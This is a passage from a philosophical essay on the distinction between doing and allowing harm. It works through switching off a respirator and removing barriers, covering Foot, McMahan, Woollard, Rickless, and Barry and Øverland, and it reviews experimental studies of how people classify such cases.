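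The proposal also wrongly counts some obvious killers as merely allowing harm. In many guns, a small catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger disconnects the sear, and the spring then uncoils and fires the bullet. The spring and the gunpowder supply the energy, and the gunman only removes what was holding the spring back. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who used the gun as an example, calls this "causation by disconnection". It would be absurd to say that the gunman merely allowed his victim to be shot. So people can do harm without a chain of positive facts connecting them to it, because the chain from the gunman includes the absence of a catch.

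Woollard also objects that we distinguish doing from allowing even where no causal process is involved. Bennett's example contrasts putting people in danger by reporting them to the Gestapo with leaving them in danger by not lying about where they are hiding. The report may later cause their capture, but it doesn't cause the danger in the way that a push causes a fall. Given what the Gestapo want to do to them, they are in danger as soon as the Gestapo know where they are. Foot's account can cover such cases because a sequence needn't consist only of causes, but it still doesn't specify which facts belong to the sequence.

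### What is still missing

Foot's account works as long as people agree about what is part of a sequence, but Woollard sees it as only the beginning of an analysis. In 2008 she suggested that people are usually outside a sequence if they are relevant to it only through a negative fact, a fact about what wasn't there or what they didn't do. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes substantial facts, which are suited by their nature to be part of a sequence, from non-substantial facts, which normally count as conditions.

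This is a better answer to Quinn than the stipulation he rejected, because it concerns the link between a person and a harm, not whether the person moved. A doctor who presses a switch acts, but the link between this act and Clara's death is that a machine is no longer pumping air. Woollard can therefore count some actions as allowing harm. She also needs exceptions, or the gunman would count as allowing harm too, and these depend partly on whose protection a person removes. That could matter a great deal in Clara's case if the respirator in her bedroom is her own.

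The suggestion also seems to conflict with Foot's example of the actor. His staying at home is a fact about what he didn't do, so it should count as a condition of the ruined performance, yet in the same paper Woollard counts him as doing harm. Foot could probably drop the example, since it was always doubtful.

Foot expected her account to be vague in strange cases where our moral judgments are also uncertain. The patient whose nurse stops spoon-feeding him may be such a case, but Clara isn't. Many people live for years on respirators at home, and most of us who think that Ben's doctor may turn off his machine when he asks would say the same about Clara's doctor, without first asking whether her condition was getting worse.

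## When someone else removes the protection: the intruder and the safety net

Suppose Clara never asks anyone to turn off her respirator, and one night a man who hates her breaks into her house and turns it off. She dies within minutes. On Foot's account, Clara's injury started the fatal sequence and the respirator was holding it back. The intruder removed that obstacle, so he only allowed her to die, though almost everyone else would say he killed her.

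Foot can say that the intruder allowed Clara's death without excusing him, since she thought that a man who lets his child starve can be a murderer. It is harder for her to explain what the intruder did wrong. She held that people who allow a death can usually violate only a right to aid, and a stranger owes Clara no aid. The intruder never had to buy her a respirator or keep one running. If he only let her die, it is hard to see which of her rights he violated.

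Foot could reply that the intruder aimed at Clara's death, which made it wrong for him to allow it, just as it is wrong to let the beggar starve because we want his body. But suppose the intruder is a thief who only wants to sell the machine. He wouldn't mind if Clara survived, and he still seems to have killed her.

### The greedy son

In the early 1990s the American philosopher Dan Brock used a case like this to make a point about doctors. A woman with a disease like Ben's can't live without a respirator. She is mentally competent, finds her life unbearable and keeps asking to come off the machine. Most people think her doctor should do as she asks, and that in doing so he would be allowing her to die. But her greedy son fears that a long hospital stay will use up his inheritance, and he doesn't believe she will ever stop treatment. He goes into her room while she is sedated and takes out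 the breathing tube, and she dies. When the staff confront him, he says he didn't kill her, because she died of her disease.

Brock thought we would rightly dismiss this as sophistry. But the son physically did the same thing the doctor would have done, with the same result. Brock inferred that if the son killed his mother, the doctor would have killed her too. He thought, though, that facts such as the patient's consent, the doctor's good intentions, and the authority his role gives him to stop treatment could justify the killing.

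Foot could accept that conclusion for a patient like Ben, who has asked, but not for patients who can't say what they want, because she thought doctors may sometimes turn off those patients' respirators but may never kill them.

The weak step in Brock's argument is the inference that the son and the doctor do the same thing because they make the same movements. A woman who gets into a car and drives off may be going to work or stealing the car, depending on whose it is. Whether someone kills might also depend on more than movements. But stealing depends on who has a right to the property, and most philosophers in this dispute want to identify killings without first settling questions about rights. So Foot's defenders need to find a difference, other than the son's wrongdoing, that makes him a killer and the doctor not.

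### A net, a trapdoor and a gun

The same problem arises outside hospitals. The best-known case comes from Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). A man jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter puts up a net that stands by itself and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy did nothing to the jumper, who was already falling, so on Foot's account the enemy allowed the death.

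The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case from the philosophers Vihvelin and Tomkow, in which an innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose round his neck and somebody pulls the lever. The lever only removes the floor. Schaffer pointed out that the trigger in many guns likewise only releases a catch. If removing an obstacle always counted as allowing, hangmen and gunmen would merely be letting their victims die.

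Foot has a good reply to these last two cases. Samuel Rickless, who defends her view of barrier removal, says that nothing was threatening the man on the gallows until somebody pulled the lever, so pulling it started the fatal sequence. The same is true of the gunman's victim.

To say that Clara's doctor allows her death, Foot needs to count a sequence as under way even if it has been at a standstill for twenty years. Someone could then say that a sequence was also under way for the man on the gallows, with the floor holding back his fall. The difference is that Clara's injury took away an ability she needed to stay alive, while the condemned man has lost no ability and only needs a floor, as everyone does.

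That reply doesn't help with the net or with Clara's intruder, because in both cases, before the villain arrived, something was already killing the victim or would have been if not for the barrier.

### McMahan's three questions

McMahan accepted Foot's verdict on the doctor but rejected her verdict on the intruder. To explain the difference, he compared cases in which people remove barriers they put up themselves.

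A Dutch boy sees a crack in a dike and puts his finger in it to save the town from a flood. After hours with nobody coming to help, he gets bored and hungry, pulls out his finger and goes home, and the flood drowns many people. McMahan thinks the boy let them die. In another case, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before any toxic chemicals get into the water supply. Years later he returns and removes the seal, and the chemicals kill someone. McMahan thinks the worker killed that person.

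The boy and the worker each removed their own barrier. But the boy had to keep his finger in the dike, whereas the worker's seal needed nothing more from him. People who drank the water would have been safe if the worker had stayed away, so they no longer depended on him.

From cases like these, McMahan drew three questions to ask about anyone who takes away a protection.

- Did this person provide it?
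- Does it sustain itself, or does it need more from the provider?
- Is it already working?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs more from him or isn't working yet. Otherwise he does the harm.

The third question accounts for a variation on the burning building in which the firefighter himself moves the net from under one falling man to catch five others. The net needs nothing more from him to work, but it hasn't caught anyone yet. On McMahan's rule he lets the one man die, while the enemy, who moved a net that someone else had provided, killed the man it would have caught. The rule also covers a donor who discovers that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village. He phones and cancels the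 payment. Because the money is his and hasn't reached anyone, he lets the villagers die.

In his later book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) explains why it should matter who provided the aid. People who withdraw their own help are only ceasing to save someone, which is a way of not saving them. He imagines a swimmer who tries to tow a drowning man to shore. The man panics and clutches at the swimmer so wildly that both may drown, so the swimmer shoves him off and swims away. The shove is an act, and the man drowns because of it. But if the swimmer had never tried to help, he would only have let the man drown, and it seems absurd that trying could turn him into a killer.

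A third person who dragged the two apart, by contrast, would be ending a rescue that wasn't his, and the drowning man would have been better off if the intruder had never come along. For this reason McMahan thinks Foot was wrong to class every removal of a barrier as allowing. He thinks it counts as allowing only when the person who removes the barrier has been providing it.

### The doctor and the stranger

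McMahan's rule doesn't apply directly to Ben's doctor, who probably doesn't own the respirator and may not have been on duty when Ben first needed it. McMahan's solution is that one person can act on behalf of another. Suppose two doctors care for a patient in shifts, and one connects her to a machine that the other later disconnects. If disconnecting her would count as letting her die when the first doctor does it, it also counts when the second does, because both act as the doctor in charge of the case. This would be true even if the first doctor had since died. Similarly, if you were attached to the violinist and couldn't reach the switch, a doctor who pressed it for you would be acting on your behalf.

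The rule also requires that the respirator still need something from its provider. McMahan thinks the aid is continuing because the respirator uses the hospital's power and staff, and nobody else can use it while Ben is on it. He thinks this is enough even though the respirator can run for hours without anyone touching it, which makes it look more like the seal on the pipe than the finger in the dike. So Ben's doctor lets him die by switching it off, but a stranger who pressed the same switch would kill him.

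This gives Foot's side an answer to Brock. The greedy son and the doctor make the same movements, but the doctor stops a rescue that he and his colleagues were carrying out, and the son stops someone else's.

McMahan also has to account for the anaesthetist who paralyses a patient for an operation and then turns off the respirator. The anaesthetist was providing the machine, so turning it off is in itself letting the patient die. But McMahan holds that it also makes giving the drug a killing, because the drug created the threat and the anaesthetist then allowed it to take effect. Foot also concludes that the anaesthetist kills the patient, but by a more direct argument.

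Two further cases, neither of them McMahan's, show how much depends on acting for someone. Suppose Ben's doctor is slow to come, and Ben asks his brother to switch off the respirator. The brother didn't provide it and doesn't work for the hospital, so on McMahan's rule he seems to kill Ben. It would be odd if Ben counted as killed only because the person he asked wasn't on the staff. McMahan could say that the brother acts for Ben, who is entitled to end his own treatment. But then Ben's right to refuse treatment would decide the case, and it would no longer matter who provided the respirator.

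The rule works better in Clara's case, if we suppose she bought her respirator and pays the people who look after it. She is then more or less her own provider. A doctor who turns it off at her request is acting for her, and she lets herself die with his help. If he turned it off without asking her, he would be in the same position as the intruder.

McMahan admits that his idea of providing aid is vague, because people can provide it without effort or even without knowing. Suppose the prow of your boat happens to be pushing an unconscious man towards the shore. You notice him, but you drop anchor because you want to fish. McMahan says you let him drown, although you never set out to save him.

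### Is the answer a moral judgement in disguise?

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) argues that McMahan has broken one of his own rules. He and his critics agree that we must be able to tell whether someone killed without first asking whether he did wrong, or the argument is circular. McMahan thinks people break this rule when they say a mother killed her baby by not feeding it. In his view, she strictly let it die, and they call it killing because they want to condemn her. His critics think he breaks it in the opposite direction with doctors, by calling some withdrawals of aid letting die because he finds them permissible.

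Their evidence is McMahan's claim that aid can be continuing even if the provider has nothing more to do, as long as it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider. What properly belongs to someone is what he has a right to use. So when McMahan says that a provider lets the patient die by taking back his own machine, he seems to rely on the provider's right to take it back.

The two critics propose a test that doesn't rely on moral judgments. Very roughly, you let something happen if it would still have happened had you made no decision about it. If Ben's doctor had made no decision, the machine would have kept running and Ben would have lived. So the doctor caused Ben's death, whoever owned the machine. They don't say that the doctor killed Ben, because they think the disease killed him and the doctor only caused it to do so. In their view, neither distinction matters morally.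 They find it absurd that we might have to continue help we were free never to give.

Their test is close to the trance test that Bennett got from reading Foot, and it too makes the verdict depend on how the respirator is designed. The critics can accept this because they give the difference no moral weight, but Foot can't because she does.

They also argue that McMahan misuses the word "let". They say that a doctor who leaves the machine on lets Ben live, and on McMahan's view a doctor who turns it off lets Ben die, so the doctor lets something happen whatever he does. But they think you can let a thing happen only if you could prevent it by acting. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone holding a dog by its lead can let it go, and if he doesn't, we say that he is holding it, not that he is letting it stay. Similarly, a doctor who leaves Ben's machine running is keeping him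 alive rather than letting him live.

Their case about fish is more awkward. McMahan accepts that if you breed fish in an aquarium and then take them out of the water, you let them die, though he calls this a murky area. Suppose a fish from the sea has slipped in among them. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* points out that if you emptied the tank, you would be killing that fish but letting the others die.

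The critics try to set aside moral feelings by considering a person's own death, since few people think killing yourself is worse than letting yourself die. Suppose you are sheltering from a blizzard beside a fire that you have to keep feeding. If you stop feeding it, you let yourself die of cold. If you walk out into the snow, you don't merely let yourself die, even though you ended warmth that you were providing. McMahan might compare you to a rescuer who brings a man ashore and then carries him back out to sea, which McMahan counts as killing. But the fire still needed your help, as the dike needed the finger, so it isn't obvious that he can make this comparison.

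The charge of relying on moral judgements applies to only part of McMahan's account. The boy had his finger in the dike and the swimmer was towing the drowning man, and these are plain facts. Ownership matters only when the provider has stopped acting and his equipment is providing the protection. A respirator is such a case, so the charge does apply there.

Another example in the article is a problem for Foot. A machine gives a dying patient a drug to which his body adapts so thoroughly that he would quickly die of shock if it stopped. The doctors then find that the drug won't prolong his life, because his disease will kill him at the same moment as the shock would. If they turn off the machine, they cause him to die of shock instead. The critics think it would be unreasonable to forbid this when nothing else is at stake, and conclude that killing can't always be harder to justify than letting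 die. Foot would probably have to say that the doctors, like the anaesthetist, initiate the fatal sequence and so may turn off the machine only if the patient has agreed, though it is hard to see whom that restriction would protect.

### One respirator and five patients

Rickless discusses a case in which a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator that the patient needs to survive. Five more patients arrive who will also die without the respirator, which we have to suppose they can share. To save the five, the doctor takes it from the first patient, who has not asked to die, and the first patient dies. Most people think this is much more like giving a scarce drug to five people instead of one than like cutting up one patient for his organs. Philosophers have taken four main positions on the removal of barriers, and these explain the case with varying success.

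The first, which Quinn and Bennett hold, is that whoever removes a barrier does the harm, since the harm happens because of something that person did. This is clearly right about the intruder, the net and the gallows. But it also makes killers of the doctor and of the donor who cancels a payment from his own account. Quinn would then have to explain why a doctor may kill one patient to save five by moving a respirator but not by removing his organs. Bennett avoids this problem only because he thinks the distinction between doing and allowing has no moral weight.

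Rickless defends the second position, that removing a barrier to an existing threat is always a way of allowing harm. This fits the case of the doctor and the five patients well, but it fits the enemy and the net badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rickless thinks that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He asks us to imagine a passer-by who moves the net from under one man to catch five. We are much less inclined to think that the passer-by has done harm, although he does the same thing to the net. If Rickless is right, we call the enemy a killer because we object to his motive.

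The test is fair because it changes the motive and keeps the deed, but the passer-by also saves five people. To find out whether malice is what matters, we also need a case in which someone with good motives saves five lives by removing a barrier that isn't available for everyone's use. Suppose the five patients need a respirator and the nearest one is Clara's. The hospital staff take it from her bedroom while she sleeps. They act without malice and save five lives, but most of us would be horrified, and Rickless would have to treat them the same as the doctor who moved the hospital's own machine.

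*Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) also disputes Rickless's position, arguing that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. It appeals to cases of self-defence and to cases in which people reasonably believe that an obstacle will stay in place. Both apply to Clara. She could surely use force to stop the intruder from pressing the switch, but not to make a passing stranger bring her a spare battery. And she went to sleep that night because she expected the machine to keep working.

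### Whose barrier is it?

McMahan holds the third position, that removing a barrier is sometimes doing and sometimes allowing. His rule gives the expected verdict on the five patients. The doctor provided the respirator and it still draws on the hospital's resources, so she lets the first patient die, whereas a visitor who wheeled the machine across the ward would kill him. The rule probably does worst on the gallows case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hangman who owns the trapdoor is providing the floor, which still uses his resources, so he seems only to let the man die when he pulls the lever.

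Woollard also takes the third position, but she asks whose barrier it is. Her example, in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019), is a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope. A car in its path would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and the boulder crushes Victor. Bob did the harm if the car was Victor's, but allowed it if the car was his own. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

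Her explanation draws on her view that an absence usually isn't part of a sequence. But we normally expect other people to leave alone things that belong to us and that we are using. If someone removes one of these things, its absence counts as a change in the world, and so as part of the sequence that leads to the harm.

Blair's (2015) review of Woollard's book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, gives the full rule. The absence of a barrier can be part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, if its owner had legitimately set it up to protect him, or if he had some claim to it besides needing it. So the enemy kills the jumper, because the firefighter put the net there for the jumper. The intruder, the thief and the hospital staff would all kill Clara. The doctor with five patients lets the first patient die, provided that patient's only claim to the hospital's machine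 is that he needs it, since the five need it too. If the hospital had promised it to him for the week, the verdict might change.

In the 2008 version of the rule, Woollard said that people do harm if they remove a barrier that is in use and isn't made up of their own resources. She meant this to cover the gun, reasoning that the gunman interferes with other people's plans. But the catch in a murderer's own gun belongs to him, and nobody else has plans for it, so the rule doesn't cover it.

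Blair raises other difficulties for Woollard's account. Suppose someone pushes a car down a slope with a man inside. A rock at the bottom would stop it, but the rolling car sets off a landslide that sweeps the rock away, and the car goes over a cliff. The pusher clearly killed the man. Yet the chain from the push to the fall includes the absence of a rock that the man didn't own, so on Woollard's account the pusher seems only to have allowed his death.

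Woollard suggested to Blair that the push matters in another way. If somebody else had moved the rock, the man's death would still have depended on the push. By contrast, when John kicks a rock out of the way of a vehicle that is already rolling, he contributes only the rock's absence. Blair replies with the example of a stabbing. A knife in the heart kills by stopping the blood that would have reached the brain. Stabbing someone this way is obviously killing them, even though the death wouldn't have depended on the stabbing if something else had already stopped the blood.

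Woollard also counts an absence as part of a sequence if it goes against what we normally take for granted, as when someone removes all the oxygen from a room. This might cover the missing blood too. Blair objects that a stabbing would still be a killing in a place where people were used to stabbings.

Perhaps the bigger concern is that Woollard, like McMahan, relies on moral judgements, since ownership is a matter of rights. But the circularity is less direct than the one that worried McMahan's critics. To decide whether taking Victor's car counts as killing, she asks whose car it is, not whether taking it is wrong. People can usually settle who owns a car without having any view about killing.

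### A third kind

On the fourth position, removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three versions. Matthew Hanser calls this third category preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally on a par with letting die, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who takes them away. Timothy Hall calls it denying someone resources, and thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling but, unlike Foot, don't treat enabling as a kind of allowing.

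According to Barry and Øverland, someone who does harm performs an action that leads to it by a complete causal process. Someone who enables harm also acts, but no complete causal process connects the action to the harm. Someone who merely allows harm neither acts nor is connected to the harm by such a process. Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. So a reason that justifies the doctor in refusing the first patient the respirator might not justify her in taking it from him.

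The best evidence for a third kind is that everyone agrees about pushing a vehicle off a cliff and about failing to stop one, but people disagree about kicking away a rock that would have stopped it. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, also reports surveys that support a separate category. In another case, from Barry and Øverland, someone removes a rock that holds a cart's wheel in place at the top of a hill, and the cart rolls down and injures a man. They class this as doing harm because it releases energy stored in the cart. Their account also explains why shooting someone is doing harm, since pulling the trigger releases energy stored in a spring.

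Woollard asks what releasing energy has in common with transferring it, if either can make a causal process complete. The answer matters for Foot's view because her own example of enabling was pulling out a plug and letting the water flow. Pulling the plug also releases stored energy, so on Barry and Øverland's account it looks like doing. A respirator is like the plug in that it is already holding something back, but turning it off releases no energy into the patient.

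Woollard's main objection is that removals of barriers differ too much to form one moral category. Bob needs a far stronger justification to take Victor's car than to take his own. Barry and Øverland also say that you clearly may not remove a rock to save your own limb from one runaway cart if this lets a second cart kill somebody else, but Woollard doesn't find this clear at all. Hanser and Hall avoid the objection only by making the morality of such cases depend on who has a claim to the barrier, which is the same question Woollard raises.

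The table sets out the verdicts, with Clara's intruder added.

| | Quinn, Bennett | Rickless | McMahan | Woollard | Barry and Øverland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor moves the hospital's respirator to save five | Does | Allows | Allows | Allows | Enables |
| Donor cancels a payment from his own income | Does | Allows | Allows | Allows | Enables |
| Enemy pulls away the firefighter's net | Does | Allows | Does | Does | Enables |
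| Intruder turns off Clara's own respirator | Does | Allows | Does | Does | Enables |

### Foot's remark about who is responsible

In the table, only McMahan and Woollard put the doctor and the intruder on opposite sides without using a third category. Foot's test of who started the sequence can't separate them, because Clara's paralysis is the same whoever presses the switch. But her 1977 remark suggests a difference, since she singled out people who end a treatment they are responsible for giving. That describes the doctors but not the intruder, the thief or the greedy son.

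McMahan's first question, about who provided the aid, is close to this remark, and he gives a reason that Foot didn't spell out. People who end their own help leave the patient where he would have been without them, while an intruder leaves him worse off than if the intruder had never come.

Foot could therefore have kept both ideas as requirements. Removing an obstacle would then count as allowing a death only if you did not start the fatal sequence and the obstacle was help that you, or the people you act for, were giving. The anaesthetist fails the first condition, the intruder fails the second, and Ben's doctor meets both.

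Foot could also have kept her classification and widened the right to non-interference. She compared that right to the right to a private parking space, which nobody has to clear of snow for you. But if you had put a roof over the space, a neighbour who took the roof away would be interfering with you, even though only the snow then blocked the space. If the neighbour had lent you the roof, he could normally ask for it back. On this view, the intruder allows Clara's death but still violates her right to non-interference.

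The first change makes the line between doing and allowing depend partly on whose help it is, even though Foot wanted that line to explain people's rights. The second change keeps the line where she drew it, but she could no longer say that people who allow a death usually violate only a right to aid.

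## How people classify switching off a machine: the experiments

In the disputes about the doctor, the intruder and the safety net, philosophers appeal to what most people would say, for example that Ben's doctor lets him die and that the intruder kills Clara. Such judgments support a theory of doing and allowing only if people don't reach them by first deciding who behaved badly. Foot claims to describe a distinction we already draw. If people called a withdrawal "killing" only because they disapproved of it, it would be circular to say that Ben's doctor may turn off the machine because he is only letting Ben die.

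Since 2008, psychologists and philosophers have tested this by giving people short stories, changing a detail, and asking them to describe what happened.

### Two doctors who do the same thing

Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) reported a pair of experiments in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*. In one of their stories, which Knobe (2010) reprints in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, an unconscious homeless man arrives in an emergency room after his organs have shut down, and a nurse connects him to a respirator. With it he could live for a week or two, but he would never wake up. The doctor disconnects him, and he quickly dies.

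The researchers randomly gave participants one of two versions, which differ only in what the doctor thinks. In one, he thinks that the poor man should die with dignity and not spend his last days attached to a horrible machine. In the other, he thinks that "this bum deserves to die" and is wasting his time and resources. Participants then chose whether to say that the doctor ended the man's life or allowed it to end. They tended to say "allowed" for the compassionate doctor and "ended" for the contemptuous one. Even among readers of the compassionate version, people who thought euthanasia was generally wrong were less inclined to say "allowed".

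On Foot's account, both doctors allow the death. Both want the man to die, so the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it doesn't separate them. Foot could say that the contemptuous doctor lacks charity, but his opinion of the patient doesn't help cause the death.

The man can't say what he wants, and in such cases Foot holds that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill him. If we classified the disconnection as the participants did, her rule would sometimes permit it when the doctor is kind and always forbid it when he isn't.

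The result fits Rickless's suspicion that malice distorts our judgments about removing barriers. But we can't tell from it whose judgment was distorted. Contempt may have led some people to exaggerate what the doctor did, or compassion may have led others to play it down.

### Carts and rocks

Barry and colleagues adapted Bennett's stories about a vehicle on a slope. In their versions, a cart rolls downhill and injures a man called Tom. John either pushes the cart (Push), fails to put a rock in its way (Stayback), or takes away a rock that would have stopped it (Remove). Remove is the closest of these to switching off a respirator. In another story, Interpose, John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's path.

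Each story had a culpable version, in which John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to. The researchers ran three experiments, each with 240 people in the United States recruited online. Each person read one version, so 30 people judged each version in each experiment. In one experiment, participants chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In another, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the last, they rated how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (fully).

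| Story | "Allowing", when the only other choice was "doing" | "Doing", out of three choices | "Allowing", out of three choices | "Enabling", out of three choices | John should compensate Tom (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 17% | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Push, innocent | 43% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Stayback, culpable | 90% | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Stayback, innocent | 93% | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.6 |
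| Interpose, culpable | 40% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Interpose, innocent | 60% | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Remove, culpable | 37% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.9 |
| Remove, innocent | 80% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.5 |

If Foot is right, people should classify Remove as they classify Stayback. When participants have only two choices, their answers for the two cases are nearly the same if John is innocent, but if he is culpable, most agree with Bennett that he does the harm. Barry and colleagues acknowledge that this shift might come from what John knew rather than how people judged him morally, since the two versions differ in both respects.

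Disapproval can't explain everything in the table, though. A man who knows that a cart is about to hit Tom, and could easily stop it, behaves badly if he does nothing, yet 90 per cent of people said that he allowed the harm. So they weren't simply using "doing" for bad behaviour and "allowing" for the rest. Their opinion of John seems to have mattered more in Remove, where it is less clear how to describe what he did, but too few people read each version for the researchers to show that it mattered more in one story than in another.

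Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling is a category of its own. The best evidence is Interpose, where 53 per cent chose "enabling" even when John was culpable, compared with 13 per cent in the culpable version of Push. The evidence from Remove is weaker. When John was culpable, eleven people chose "enabling", ten chose "doing" and nine chose "allowing", as we might expect if participants had no settled view.

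In the innocent version of Push, John pushed the cart that hit Tom. Philosophers agree that this is doing harm, but 53 per cent of participants called it enabling. They had no way to say that he did harm by accident, so perhaps they chose the option that sounded least like an accusation. If so, some of the people who chose "enabling" in the other stories may have had the same reason.

The compensation ratings avoid this problem because participants answered a moral question directly. When John was culpable, people thought he owed Tom about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more than for standing by. When he was innocent, they thought he owed no more for removing the rock than for standing by. People seem to think we owe something for harm we do even if we couldn't have known about it, but owe much for harm we enable only if we are to blame.

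This is awkward for Foot if removing the rock and standing by both count only as allowing the harm, unless she widens the right to non-interference to cover removing some obstacles.

### Patients who agree and patients who object

Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020), in *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?*, studied medical decisions directly. The participants were 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople (students of other subjects). Everyone read about a doctor who doesn't connect a patient to a respirator, a doctor who takes out a patient's breathing tube, and a doctor who gives a lethal injection. Half read versions in which the patient wanted what the doctor did, and half read versions in which the patient opposed it.

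After each story, participants said whether the doctor ended the patient's life or allowed it to end, and whether the doctor or the illness caused the death. According to *What counts as killing and what as letting die?*, an account of the study for general readers, they also chose whether to say that the doctor killed the patient, let the patient die, or enabled the death.

Hannikainen, Monasterio-Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias (2020) explain that the study compared two theories. According to the first, people use "killing" for acts and "letting die" for omissions. The second, from the bioethicists Gert, Culver and Clouser, holds that a doctor kills when he breaches his duty to preserve the patient's life, and that this duty depends partly on what the patient has refused.

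The results favoured the view that duty matters. If the patient agreed, participants tended to say that the illness caused the death and the doctor allowed it, but if the patient objected, they tended to say that the doctor caused the death and ended the patient's life. Whether the doctor acted or omitted to act had a smaller effect, and only on laypeople. Only consent affected the answers of medical students and professionals.

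Foot's account differs from both theories. It groups taking out the tube with never connecting the respirator, and sets the lethal injection apart. On her account, consent affects whether the doctor may do these things, but not how they are classified. The results therefore count against her account as a description of how people talk, particularly because consent also changed what people said about the injection.

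One explanation for the answers about injection is that "allow" can also mean "permit", a sense Foot set aside. A doctor who gives a patient the injection she asked for allows her life to end in the same sense that parents allow a child to stay up late. But this can't be the whole explanation, since participants also changed their minds about whether the illness or the doctor caused the death.

Many participants chose "enabled" when it was an option. They were more likely to choose it over "killed" when the patient had agreed, which again suggests that people prefer the word partly because it is milder.

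None of the stories quite isolates Foot's distinction. That would also require a story in which a doctor starts the fatal sequence and then fails to act. For example, an anaesthetist might paralyse a patient for an operation and then fail to turn on the respirator. If people called this killing, but not leaving Ben's respirator off, they would be distinguishing the cases by what started the sequence, as Foot does.

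### What clinicians say

Evidence from doctors is mixed. Many of those interviewed for *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* thought it acceptable to let a patient die by withholding or withdrawing treatment, but wrong to kill one. Those who generally favoured euthanasia thought this distinction irrelevant because they cared about the patient's choice and the doctor's good intentions. As in the experiment with the homeless man, people's use of the distinction was related to their view of euthanasia. But the interviews can't show whether drawing the distinction led doctors to oppose euthanasia or the reverse.

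Spranzi's *Euthanasia and end-of-life decisions* discusses a study of how intensive-care doctors see decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment. The doctors' experience fit neither the view that withdrawing treatment is equivalent to withholding it nor the view that both differ sharply from euthanasia. Foot holds versions of both views, so the doctors' experience supports her no more than the experiments do.

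Some more recent surveys don't test how people classify switching off a machine. Mroz (2025) asked doctors in North America, Europe and Australia what they would prefer if they had advanced cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The survey had already defined euthanasia as ending a life by giving drugs, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have counted turning off a respirator as euthanasia.

### Bias, or part of the concept?

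Moral opinions might affect these classifications in two ways. People might have a non-moral concept of allowing but misapply it when they are angry or sympathetic, or moral considerations might be part of the concept itself. Foot would much prefer the first explanation, because then there would still be a correct answer about whether Ben's doctor allows his death, and careful people could find it.

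Knobe argues for the second. He says that if people were merely biased, they would be like a prosecutor who decides whom to blame and then looks for evidence, and he thinks experiments have gone against this view. In one of them, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme without caring that it will harm the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally, but that if the programme had helped the environment, he would not have helped it intentionally. The patients gave the same pattern of answers, although their damage leaves them with much weaker emotional responses than other people.

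But that experiment tested judgments about intentional action, not about doing and allowing, and Knobe accepts that people might be biased without feeling any emotion. A closer parallel is his story about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Only the assistant was allowed to take pens, and most people say the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't. If breaking a rule makes someone look more like a cause, a doctor who ignores a patient's wishes will look more like the cause of the patient's death.

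Wrongness can't be part of the concept of killing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we readily speak of killing in self-defence, and letting your children die by not feeding them is appalling. At most, moral considerations influence which of several conditions we identify as the cause of death.

Some experiments also suggest that people don't call acts killings simply because they disapprove of them. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that an agent's intentions affected whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. If disapproval alone explained the classification, the same factors should have affected both answers. But because different factors affected them, the result also doesn't support the view that we judge acts wrong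 because we have classified them as killings. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgments mainly by affecting whom people see as the cause. Foot needs roughly this order, in which people judge what happened before they judge whether it was wrong. Classifications and moral judgments may well influence each other.

Another worry is that our answers depend on how someone describes a case. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people chose between two plans for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the plan that was certain to save 200. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22 per cent chose that plan. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and some philosophers suspect that this is why killing seems worse than letting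 die. This effect could easily influence judgments about the respirator, because when Ben's doctor turns it off, Ben loses his life compared with staying on the machine, but only stops gaining compared with never having had it.

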